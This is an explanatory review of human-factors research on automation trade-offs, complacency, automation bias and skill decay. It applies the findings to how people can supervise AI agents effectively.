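Most of the tasks also consist of separate judgements, whereas agents work through long sequences in which one step affects the next. If an agent gets each of 60 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all 60 without a mistake about 55% of the time. If a reviewer's bad corrections reduce the rate to 98% per step, that falls to about 30%. But agents often correct their own mistakes, and a reviewer who catches a wrong plan at the start can prevent dozens of later errors. A one-point loss of accuracy on single judgements could therefore become a large loss or a gain over a whole job, depending on when the reviewer steps in.

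## Routine gains and failure losses as automation rises

A person who supervises a machine may have to take over its work when it fails. Researchers have long suspected that the more a machine does, the better person and machine perform while it works properly (routine performance) and the worse they perform when it fails (failure performance). They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If it holds, keeping people involved in the work gives up some capability in routine operation and recovers some of it when the machine fails.

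Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of these researchers, with Angelina Sebok, defended it in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment in the meta-analysis compared at least two degrees of automation, where degree is a ranking that combines level and stage. None compared a higher level with a later stage, a pair that the ranking leaves unordered.

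### Ranks instead of effect sizes

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and, separately, by performance. Two conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Each pair of conditions counts as +1 if the more automated one did better, −1 if it did worse and 0 if they tied. Tau is the sum of these values divided by √(a × b), where a is the number of pairs that differ in automation and b is the number that differ in performance. It ranges from −1 to +1.

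In one experiment, for example, three groups used aids with low, medium and high automation and then had to work without them. The low and medium groups tied, and the high group did worse than both. The two pairs that include the high group each count −1 and the tied pair counts 0, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

The researchers averaged the taus across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
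|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The gain in routine performance is the best supported of the four results (p < 0.001). The loss when automation fails is less certain (p = 0.03). Of the nine experiments that tested it, five found a loss, two found no effect and two tended in the opposite direction. The evidence for a drop in workload is weaker than the reported p-value of about 0.05 suggests, because the t-value of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11.

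Tau gives the direction of an effect but not its size. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference, however small, produces a tau of +1 or −1. The averages therefore don't show that the routine gain is larger than the failure loss.

Tau also misses effects that don't rise or fall steadily across the ranking. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people's performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. When the machine failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. But the experiment's tau for failure performance is only 0.03, presumably because its levels mixed four functions and only one mattered much for recovery.

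The −0.29 for situation awareness is partly a second measure of failure. Some experiments measured awareness by asking people what they knew about the system. For others, the meta-analysis treated errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. The figure is therefore weak evidence that lost awareness causes the failures.

### The line between analysing and choosing

The researchers then looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse. Six experiments compared machines that only gather or analyse information with machines that also choose or carry out actions. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance. The meta-analysis concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a breakdown once they stop choosing actions themselves, perhaps because choosing keeps them aware of the situation.

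This led to more specific advice than the older rule that medium automation is best. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which routine performance improved without some loss when the automation failed. It recommended that people keep some role in both choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure matters.

The −0.90 is a striking number, but only two of the six experiments measured failure performance. Their taus were −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers, Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Without this pair, the average for the other seven experiments that measured failure performance is about −0.17. (The six routine figures in the paper's table average 0.74 instead of the reported 0.68, which doesn't change the pattern.)

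One of the two experiments also suggests a different boundary. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The system ran by itself until there was a fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. The student then had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student had to keep the oxygen or cabin pressure within limits by hand. Throughout, students also recorded carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared.

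The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid, the second had one that diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan. All groups worked without an aid in the first of five 40-minute blocks to set a baseline. The three aided groups then had their aids for the next three blocks and lost them in the fifth.

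The aids gave correct diagnoses for six faults in each block. In the fourth block, they also gave a wrong diagnosis for a seventh fault. The researchers had told the students that the aids were very reliable but imperfect and warned them to check every diagnosis.

| | Aid diagnoses | Aid also recommends actions | Aid also acts, after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to order the right repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
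| Time oxygen was out of range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen after losing the aid, compared with the first block | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

While the aids worked, students who had them got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91% for students without them. The most automated aid saved the most time and reduced workload the most. The lumberjack effect predicts these routine gains.

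The failure loss is less clear. After the aids disappeared, all three groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as before, and faster than in the first block. The groups differed only in their control of the oxygen, and that result comes from an analysis that compared the first two groups combined with the third. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak.

It also doesn't fit the meta-analysis's boundary between analysing and choosing. Students whose aid recommended actions recovered about as well as students who chose every action themselves. Recovery was worse only when the aid carried the actions out. Endsley and Kaber's experiment points the same way, so the boundary that matters for recovery may be between choosing an action and carrying it out.

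### When the machine is wrong but keeps working

The meta-analysis counted something as failure performance only if the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. An AI agent can also fail by continuing to work with a wrong diagnosis or a bad plan. Manzey and colleagues tested this kind of failure in their seventh fault, when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid got the fault wrong. Automation made people much more likely to err on this fault, but the degree of automation made no significant difference.

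Other experiments have found that failures do more harm when the automation does more. Manzey and colleagues describe one from 2001, in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, especially when it recommended a response. In a 2007 experiment on military command decisions, Ericka Rovira and colleagues also found that accuracy fell most when a faulty aid had recommended one specific decision.

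These two experiments are better evidence than the −0.90 figure for a boundary between analysing and choosing, at least for wrong advice. They matter for AI agents because a supervisor can accept a recommendation as it stands, but must still decide what to do when given only a description of the problem.

### An experiment scored as finding no effect

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and keep clear of other aircraft themselves. Controllers would manage the overall flow and step in only if two aircraft came too close. They would probably need help to see conflicts coming because they would have far fewer fixed routes to rely on, so the researchers gave them an aid that detected potential conflicts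 between pairs of aircraft.

In the first experiment, the aid worked reliably, improving the controllers' performance and reducing their mental workload. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

That sounds like the lumberjack effect, yet the meta-analysis scored the study zero on all six of its measures. The zero for failure performance follows from the scoring rule. With 20 controllers, performance with the faulty aid did not differ significantly from performance without it (p = 0.14), so the two conditions counted as a tie. The zero for routine performance is harder to explain, because a reliable aid did improve performance significantly.

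The study is therefore weak evidence for the trade-off, and the zeros make it look more like evidence against the trade-off. The controllers also always worked with the less reliable aid last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result.

### When the trade is worth making

Whether more automation pays depends on the size of the gain, the size of the loss and how often failures happen. Suppose a team scores 80 on routine cases and 60 on failures with low automation. With high automation, it scores 90 and 20. If a share p of cases are failures, the average scores are

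low automation: 80 × (1 − p) + 60 × p = 80 − 20p

high automation: 90 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 90 − 70p

High automation wins as long as p is below 0.2, so it is the better choice unless at least one case in five is a failure. In general, the break-even point is

G / (G + L)

where G is what high automation gains on a routine case and L is what it loses on a failure. Here that is 10/(10 + 40).

If a failure under high automation destroys something valuable and scores −940 instead of 20, L becomes 1,000 and the break-even point falls to 10/1,010, or just under 1%. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, high automation is still better by about 9 points per case, but at one in fifty it is worse by about 10.

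Both versions of the example would score +1 for routine performance and −1 for failure performance in the meta-analysis. A designer can learn from the meta-analysis which way the trade-off tends to run, but has to measure G and L for the specific task.

A low failure rate is also hard to establish. A machine that fails in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without a failure. A clean record of that length is therefore only just enough to rule out a rate above 1%, and the second version of the example needs a rate below 1%. The calculation also assumes that L stays fixed, but rarer failures may do more damage if people watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable.

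### Students and professionals

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the pattern largely disappears in the other four, and that people who design complex workplaces should not rely on it. Their doubts grew out of their own studies of nuclear control rooms, some of which they list in a talk (Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*). They think that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so that results from a task students can learn in a few hours may not carry over. These are the taus for the four experiments:

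| Task | Participants | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing unmanned aircraft | Military personnel new to the task | −0.82 | No figure | 0 |
| Scheduling several unmanned aircraft | Active-duty military personnel | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Detecting conflicts in Free Flight | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responding to ice | Airline pilots | +1 | No figure | No figure |

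The routine results are mixed, which supports the critics. But the table contains only one number for failure performance, the doubtful zero for the air traffic controllers. The pilots' performance fell more with the more automated aid when its advice was wrong, but the table excludes that result because the aid hadn't broken down completely.

The samples were also small. The routing experiment had six participants, and the scheduling experiment had three at each level of automation. The scoring rule gives a zero both to an experiment that is too small to detect a difference and to one that shows there is no difference. These four experiments don't settle whether professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect.

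Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews ran test procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with a computerised system that did none, some or nearly all of the work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed significantly.

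Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. A valve in the plant had failed, but the procedure system was still working. One would expect a working system to help the crew deal with a faulty valve, or at least to do no harm.

They also objected that the experiment measured awareness by asking operators after each scenario which readings had been important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. The operators did report feeling more cut off from the process as automation increased, as predicted.

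The most damaging objection is that the study had only eight crews. With that sample, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. All four scenarios also involved a valve that stuck open, so after the first one the crews had good reason to expect another fault.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the critics answer each objection and keep their original conclusion. They see no reason to treat null results as uninformative, and they suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

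Their point about the valve is fair, and it matters for AI agents. Someone who supervises an agent will often face a fault in the underlying system, such as a crashed database, while the agent still works. More automation could well help then. The experiment is some evidence that it does no great harm in that situation, though it gives little evidence about what happens when the agent is at fault.

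Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that it remains an open question whether the effect applies there. They point to aviation accident reports as a sign that it does. These reports show that trained crews can lose track of what their automation is doing, but they leave out the flights on which a higher degree of automation prevented an accident, so they can't show that it makes this problem worse overall.

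A larger, more recent experiment, also with students, found part of the predicted loss. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 people manage simulated air traffic. For half, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant decided whether the two would come too close and whether to move one. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. In both conditions, it missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which participants had to catch.

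Participants with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, but they did not miss significantly more of these conflicts themselves. They also raised fewer false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely. A 12-second delay is serious if two aircraft are half a minute apart but unimportant if they are ten minutes apart, so this result could support either side of the dispute.

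Keeping people busy could also backfire. In the experiment, when a participant's workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The less automated version didn't raise workload significantly in this experiment, but in a job where it did, it could lose some of its benefit for recovery.

### What keeping a person involved buys

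The routine gain from automation is fairly well established for laboratory tasks. The failure loss is probably real for such tasks, though smaller and less consistent than the −0.90 figure suggests. For professionals, neither side has enough data to settle the question. On this evidence, keeping a person in charge of choosing actions lowers routine performance but somewhat improves recovery when the automation fails.

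An approval rule may not provide the same benefit. In the life-support experiment, the most automated aid acted only after the student had confirmed its plan, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale. Those students had formal authority over every repair, yet they were the only group whose control of the oxygen got worse when the aid was no longer available. The students who recovered well had been carrying out the actions themselves. A developer who makes an agent wait for approval may therefore slow the agent down and still have a supervisor who is unprepared to take over. Approval could still be worth the delay if it stops enough bad actions, which is a separate benefit.

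None of these losses came from corrigibility, because the experiments varied how much of the work people did themselves. But the results do affect how useful it is for a system to be willing to stop. If an aid that controls the oxygen in a space capsule stops on request, somebody has to take over immediately. A programmer can take all afternoon to decide what to do next if a coding agent stops partway through repairing a shop's payment software and the old version is still running.

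In the first version of the example, high automation scored 20 on failures because the person had to take over and did it badly. If the machine could instead stop safely and wait, that score would rise to 55, L would fall from 40 to 5, and the break-even failure rate would rise from 20% to about 67%. Keeping a person in practice at choosing actions therefore matters most in jobs that can't be paused. Where a safe pause is possible, designers can let the machine do more of the routine work, provided it stops when told to.

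## Why people stop checking reliable machines

A machine that stops when told to is little help if nobody notices when it should stop. Suppose an online shop's AI agent proposes 200 refunds a day, one in 500 of them is wrong, and a clerk has to approve each one. In her first week she opens the customer's record every time, which takes 40 seconds per refund, or more than two hours a day. She finds about two errors in 1,000 refunds. Her other work piles up, so she starts opening the record for only one refund in ten.

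She now approves 180 refunds a day without looking. About every three days one of them is wrong, but she doesn't find out because she skipped the check that would have caught it. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. Each time the machine is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks it a little less, and the habit strengthens as long as it does no visible harm. When the person notices a failure, they trust the machine less and check it more.

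Complacency means checking a reliable machine less than its remaining errors warrant. Automation bias is the effect on people's decisions, and it leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when the clerk approves a bad refund. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, if a coding agent's summary leaves out a failed test, the programmer might never look for one.

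### Competing work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people worked in a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the automation detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

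After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the first group had automation that was consistently poor, so high reliability may not be the only cause. People have a reason to keep checking how well an aid is doing when its performance keeps changing, but not when it is steady.

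When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught the failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They were therefore able to do the checking, but they divided their attention differently once they had other work. A supervisor whose only task is to watch one agent may do much better than one who approves its actions between meetings.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Pilots who were more likely to double-check the automation against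 other instruments made fewer errors. Pilots also sometimes "remembered" seeing instrument readings they had expected but that had not been there.

### What an imperfect aid adds and takes away

To find out whether an aid causes errors of omission, researchers need to know how many of the same events people would miss without it. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that made this comparison, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students kept a moving target centered with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who hadn't responded by then had missed the event.

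Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It gave no message for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. In the table, the figure for wrong instructions without the aid comes from subtracting the other averages from the total.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
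|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (For unannounced events, any response counted as correct, even the wrong button, which makes both groups look slightly better.)

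The aid was still worth having if every event mattered equally, because it added about 11 correct responses and lost about six. It would have done net harm if mistakes on the last 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as mistakes on the others. This is the same trade-off between routine and failure performance, but here the aid was still running when it failed.

Someone who always followed the aid would have been right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students were right on 88.7. They corrected nearly half of the aid's 12 errors but got five of the other 88 events wrong, which almost cancelled out the gain.

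The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. People can therefore rely too much on a machine even while underrating it, so warning them that it is imperfect may not help. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered these questions afterwards, so their answers may partly be explanations for how they had behaved.

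### Looking without seeing

A clerk could open every customer's record and still approve the bad refunds. In the life-support experiment described earlier, 18 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues checked the students' mouse clicks and found that 11 of them had opened every reading needed to spot the error. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

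The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 new students, partly to find out what was happening in these cases. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but couldn't correctly say what they showed, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

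These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the pilots' false memories. They also make human oversight harder to audit. Even if a company can prove that its reviewers opened every file and scrolled to the end, and the reviewers sincerely report that everything looked normal, they may not have taken in what was on the screen.

### Eyes off the road

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed in some conditions, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared this kind of driving with ordinary driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

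With the system on, drivers looked more at things unrelated to driving and less at the road and mirrors. The difference was about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), with no sign of publication bias. There is weaker evidence that drivers also do more side tasks, such as texting. The average increase was 0.28, but it came mostly from three simulator samples. On real roads it was 0.11, which is not clearly different from zero.

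Drivers' mental workload was about the same with and without the system. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for something else to do, which brings their workload back up. That would explain why average workload doesn't fall, but the data can't confirm it. Experience with the system may also matter. In two of the road studies, with 32 and 23 drivers, those who were used to it did more side tasks when it was on.

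The meta-analysis measured where drivers looked and what they did, not whether they missed a failure. Some of the extra glances may have been sensible, since a one-second glance at a billboard on an empty motorway is less risky than five seconds on a phone in heavy traffic.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar objection to research on complacency in 2000. A person who looks at one instrument can't look at another, so they should look less often at anything that seldom fails. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki concluded that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would have checked and compare that with how often people did.

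A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a failure continues until the next check, and every check finds it if it is there. If someone checks every T minutes, the cost per minute is

c/T + λ × k × T/2

where c is the cost of one check, λ is the number of failures per minute, and k is the damage a failure does for each minute that nobody notices it. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The total cost is lowest when

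T = √(2c/(λk))

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check and 2 points for each minute a failure goes unnoticed, and the machine fails once every 100 minutes on average. The operator loses the fewest points by checking every 10 minutes, and then takes five minutes on average to find a failure. An experimenter who counted only failures found within one minute would record that the operator missed 90% of them, even though no other checking interval would have lost fewer points.

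In this model, if failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks rises from 10 minutes to 100, which means checking a tenth as often. Checking a hundredth as often would be too little.

The best rule depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the formula above, the best strategy there did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

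Manzey and colleagues took a more direct approach by listing the readings a student needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis of each fault, and those that were useful but not essential. As the first experiment went on, students opened fewer of the nonessential readings but still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. Most of the decline in checking was a sensible saving of effort, though a simple count of checks would have made it look like complacency.

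The students also saved effort in less sensible ways. They completed 97.6% of the essential checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex ones, where they also had to intervene in the system to confirm the diagnosis. The shortfall was largest for students whose aid also carried out the repair. The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, so they did less than instructed, whether or not the missed checks were worth the effort.

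The objection fits some of the other evidence less well. In the experiment with gauges and a joystick, students with the aid missed more unannounced events but weren't significantly better at keeping the target centered, so the attention they saved didn't visibly improve their main task. The 11 students who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction also don't seem efficient, because they spent time checking without any benefit.

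Skipping checks can also be sensible for a worker but bad for their employer. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop £300 and the clerk earns £15 an hour. A 40-second check costs the shop about 17p and prevents an average loss of 60p, so checking every refund saves the shop money. But if the clerk's manager only counts how many refunds she processes, each check makes her look slower, and she has no personal reason to do any.

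The remedy depends on which of these explanations is true. If checks aren't worth the effort, urging people to try harder wastes their time, and it would be better to remove the approval step or ask for approval less often. If checks are worth the effort to the organization but not to the reviewer, the reviewer's incentives need to change. Neither change is enough if the reviewer looks at the right information without taking it in.

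### Testing the remedies

Several obvious remedies have done badly in experiments. In a second study, also described in *Automation*, Skitka gave the same kind of aid to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. She told some participants that they could check its instructions and others that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

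The table compares these remedies with two others. Where the difference was significant, the first four rows give the average number of errors out of six opportunities.

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Missing what the aid didn't report |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they must check | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Showing "Verify" with each instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
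| Adding a second person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Teaching people about both kinds of error | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 | No significant effect |
| Making pilots accountable | No significant effect on performance | No significant effect on performance |
| Letting people see the aid fail early | Fell from 9 of 44 people to 2 of 44 | Not tested |

In the crew study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that pairs were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error. But the co-pilot had to do multiplication problems as well as help with monitoring, while the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that two busy reviewers are safer than one. It is weaker evidence about someone whose only job is to watch, who might do as well as the people in the 1993 experiments who had no other task.

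Teaching people about the errors reduced commissions by about a third, but they still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions. This is consistent with the 2010 review if training can reduce automation bias without preventing it. The training had no effect on omissions, which makes sense because people have no cue to look for an event the aid doesn't report, whereas wrong advice gives them something specific to check.

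The effect of accountability is harder to judge. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable, their performance didn't change significantly. But pilots who felt accountable, whether or not anyone had made them so, double-checked more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If so, an organization can't get the same benefit by assigning accountability.

The largest measured improvement came from seeing the aid fail. In two studies by Bahner and colleagues, published in 2008, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Manzey and colleagues tested this further in their second experiment, with 88 students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then saw it give either five or 20 correct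 diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure completed 97.4% of the essential checks, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted throughout. Their trust in the aid recovered gradually while their checking stayed high.

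It is less clear that the protection lasts, which matters because real reviewers may go months without seeing a failure. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who hadn't. After 20 correct diagnoses, two students who had seen a failure accepted the wrong one, compared with three who hadn't. The groups are too small to show that the benefit faded, but almost all of the difference in errors came from the shorter sessions.

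Returning a task to people from time to time might also keep them alert, and it gives them practice at the work. The experiments with alternating reliability offer some indirect support, because people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. But manual work loses some of the aid's benefit on routine events. Based on the figures from Skitka's first experiment, doing the task without the aid for ten minutes in every hour would lose about 0.8 correct responses per 100 events. To make up for this, students would have to avoid about one of the six errors that the aid caused per 100 events during the other 50 minutes. That seems achievable, although these experiments didn't test it.

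### Planting errors

An organization could keep exposing reviewers to failures by planting harmless errors in the work they review. If one real action in 1,000 is bad and the organization plants a bad one in every 100, reviewers will see errors about 11 times as often. They would then find errors often enough to keep checking. The closest evidence that this would work is the early wrong diagnosis in the experiment with 88 students, but the researchers planted it only once, in a session of a few hours at most.

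Planted errors would also let the organization measure its reviewers' hit rate. At one real error per 1,000 actions, collecting 20 would take about 20,000 actions, and the organization might never learn about the ones its reviewers missed. Twenty planted errors would give a rough first estimate within 2,000 actions. A reviewer who caught 18 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

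The method has weaknesses. The system has to block any planted action the reviewer approves, or the test itself will do damage. Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors and catch those while missing real ones, and they will spend some time on problems that don't exist. It is also hard to plant errors nobody has thought of, which may be the ones that matter most.

### The right to overrule and its use

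When a machine improves, its supervisor may catch a smaller share of its errors, even with the same authority to stop them. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which one in 100 is bad, and its reviewer stops 80% of the bad ones. Of the 1,000 bad actions, 200 get through. The developer then makes the agent ten times more reliable, and the reviewer, who now seldom finds anything, stops only 20% of the bad actions. Of the 100 bad actions, 80 get through. This invented example shows how complacency can offset much, but not all, of an improvement in reliability.

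The agent has become safer overall, so the less reliable version is not the better choice. But if the reviewer had stayed as careful as before, only 20 bad actions would have got through. The reviewer now stops 20 bad actions instead of 800, while the organization still pays for 100,000 approvals. Both the chance that an action is bad and the hit rate in the approval-value formula have fallen, so an approval step that was once easily worth its cost may no longer be.

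The agent stays just as corrigible and would accept every refusal, but it receives fewer because the reviewer has stopped noticing when to refuse. A developer who tests only whether the agent obeys an order to stop won't detect this. The experiments here used gauges, diagnoses and cars, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviewers would catch an AI agent's errors. A test of 1,053 people approving an agent's commands, discussed later, is closer to that work.

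## How unused skills fade

A clerk who stops opening customers' records can still spot a bad refund, at least for a while, but that skill may fade. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over an industrial plant in trouble requires more skill than average, but the operator may be less skilled than average by then, having lost the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

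Operators can lose hand skills, such as bringing a process smoothly to a new setting without overshooting. They can also lose the ability to diagnose a fault and plan a response, because people find knowledge harder to recall the less they use it. Some may never have learned these skills, because the process was already automated when they started. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack the same skills. Reviewing an AI agent's commands takes little dexterity, so the relevant skills are diagnosis and planning, which a reviewer may have lost or never learned.

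### What pilots keep and what they lose

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the steps and recognizing abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether the same was true of pilots who fly all the time but leave most of the work to automation. They put 16 working airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and turned off various systems.

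The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. During arrivals with the autopilot on, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 4 times out of 48, and more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude once. When they flew by hand without the display that shows pilots how to steer, these counts rose to 7 and 5, but the increases were not significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying this way.

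The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, a skill none of them practiced. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail.

| Task | Pilots who made an error |
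|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Abandon the landing at the right point | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude despite a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading despite a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading is wrong | 15 of 16 |

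The pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. When one altimeter was faulty, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. A reviewer of an AI agent could fail in the same way if she senses that a plan is odd but approves it because she can't work out why.

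Casner and colleagues didn't test these pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who still navigate by hand, so the errors don't show how much skill they had lost to automation. The test was also harder than a normal flight because the co-pilot had been told not to point out problems. Pilots who reported more stray thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer navigated, and so lost practice. But stray thoughts could also cause errors directly, even in pilots whose skills are intact.

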